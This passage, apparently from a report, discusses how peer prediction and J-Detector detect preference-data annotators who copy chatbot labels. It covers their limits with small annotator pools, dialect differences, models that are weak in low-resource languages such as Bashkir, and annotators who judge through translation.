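| GPT-4 | 0.85 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.91 (0.83) | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.88 (0.67) |
| Gemma | 0.92 (0.86) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.80 (0.58) |
| Mistral | 0.93 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.86 (0.66) |
| Phi | 0.93 (0.88) | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.85 (0.68) |

Peer prediction's advantage was large only for GPT-4. The four weaker models' answers differed from people's often enough for an older method to spot annotators who copied them as outliers. With GPT-4, the older methods sometimes did worse than guessing because they ranked cheaters above honest annotators.

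On the social media comments, peer prediction scored 0.85 for hatefulness, 0.94 for offensiveness and 0.91 for toxicity when cheaters copied GPT-4. But in the preference data, some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of these annotators may have cheated or had unusually hard comparisons.

If the team doesn't know which chatbot the annotators use, it can calculate the score with several models and keep each person's lowest result. This worked in simulations with two models. With few labels, however, each extra model makes it more likely that an honest annotator will get a low score by chance.

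### Problems in a small pool

The preference annotators labelled an average of about 180 comparisons each. Scores based on fewer shared labels can change a lot. In the worked example, if one honest annotator switches from B to A on a comparison where both had chosen B, the honest pair's score falls from 0.28 to 0.16. A second such switch lowers it to 0.04, close to the copiers' score of zero. The standard error of the honest pair's score is about 0.13 with ten shared comparisons and 0.04 with 100.

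Shared comparisons cost more because the team pays two annotators to label the same pair. If ten annotators each label 100 pairs and every pair gets two labels, the team gets 500 distinct comparisons instead of 1,000. Each annotator then shares only about 11 comparisons with any one colleague, though the program can combine all 100 that the annotator shares with the group.

Copiers also lower their honest colleagues' scores. If one of two annotators copies the model, both score about zero, and the team can't tell which one copied. If one of three copies, each honest annotator's average falls from 0.28 to 0.14, because half of their comparisons are with the copier. If nine of ten copy, the only honest annotator scores about zero. Two copiers whose chatbot gives them the same unusual labels could even score higher.

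Honest annotators can also score low because they differ from the majority. Suppose eight annotators come from one region and two from another, and the two accept word forms that the others consider wrong. The two will seem to lack the judgments that the eight share and the model doesn't explain. Different habits can also lower scores. In *Show Your Work in Swahili*, one of the two annotators chose "Tie" about half the time and the other never did, so the pair might score poorly even if both judged carefully.

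Shared training can have the opposite effect. If a team tells everyone to prefer the shorter answer when unsure, their labels may agree more than the model's label would explain, even if they do little independent reading. Friends could also score very well by copying each other's labels.

Some honest annotators agree with the model. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared an automated judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. Agreement beyond chance was 0.63 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect. If an honest annotator agrees with the team's model on every comparison, peer prediction gives them zero, the same score as a copier. Full agreement is most likely when the comparisons are easy, for example if one answer is in the wrong language. A team should therefore calculate scores on pairs where competent speakers have reason to disagree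 with the model.

### When the model is weak in the language

Language models often judge low-resource languages differently from native speakers, which could make copying easier to notice. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared scores from model judges and native speakers for Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. The scores correlated moderately for grammar (0.46) and coherence (0.33), but the correlation for whether the Bashkir was correct was only 0.16 and could have been due to chance. The model judges' average scores also covered a narrower range (1.89 to 2.89) than the native speakers' (1.16 to 3.82).

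Other languages may show similar gaps. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images in 25 languages, and most of the models were least accurate in Kazakh. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that model evaluators tend to score lower-resource languages higher. That bias could expose someone who copies a model's ratings, but it would largely cancel out in a choice between two answers in the same language.

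A wider gap helps J-Detector only if the team can train it on labels from both people and models in that language. Peer prediction needs no training examples. If the chatbot's choices are close to random, annotators who copy it will agree with their colleagues no more often than by chance, and even ordinary agreement measures may find them. But careless annotators, poor speakers of the language and speakers of a minority dialect can also score low, so a low score suggests only that someone's labels have little in common with the others'.

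The team's model must also be at least as good as the one the annotator uses. If the team runs a small open model that handles Zulu poorly while an annotator pays for a much better chatbot, the copied labels may agree with honest colleagues' labels in ways that the team's model doesn't predict. Zhang and colleagues found that labels copied from a different model were often much more strongly related to human labels than random labels were, even after accounting for the team's model.

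*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests using judgment detection to decide where extra verification is needed. Both methods are better suited to this than to deciding whom to exclude. A team could ask a low-scoring annotator to discuss a few choices or label a batch under supervision.

### Judging through a translation

Neither method directly identifies an annotator who translates both answers into English and chooses between the translations. No published study appears to have tested this, so the following is inferred from how the methods work.

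J-Detector is designed to detect a model's preferences, but here a person makes the choice. If that person prefers accurate, concise answers, the labels will still reflect this. Only the link between the labels and the quality of the original language should weaken, and J-Detector has not been trained to detect that change.

Peer prediction would probably lower such an annotator's score, but not to zero. The annotator can still notice a factual error or an unhelpful answer that the team's model missed, as honest colleagues will. Agreement should be lower mainly for pairs that differ in the language itself, such as the 12 Swahili comparisons in which annotators chose the smaller model for its better Swahili. The score could therefore look much like that of an honest annotator with different tastes.

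*M-RewardBench* (2024) had native speakers judge comparisons translated from English into Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Their choices mostly matched the original labels, which suggests that most judgments survive translation. Most disagreements came from how annotators weighed helpfulness against safety. But the original labels were based on English answers, so they could not reflect differences in the quality of the Hindi or Indonesian.

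*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested models rather than people. Translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 18% to 51%, still far below the 80% it reached on English material. Translation can help a model that handles a language poorly and still lose information. The same may be true for an annotator who reads the language poorly.

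A more direct test would plant pairs of answers with the same content, one of them in clumsy or ungrammatical language. A fluent reader should usually choose the better-written answer, but someone reading translations would often have to guess, unless the translation tool carried the clumsiness over into English.
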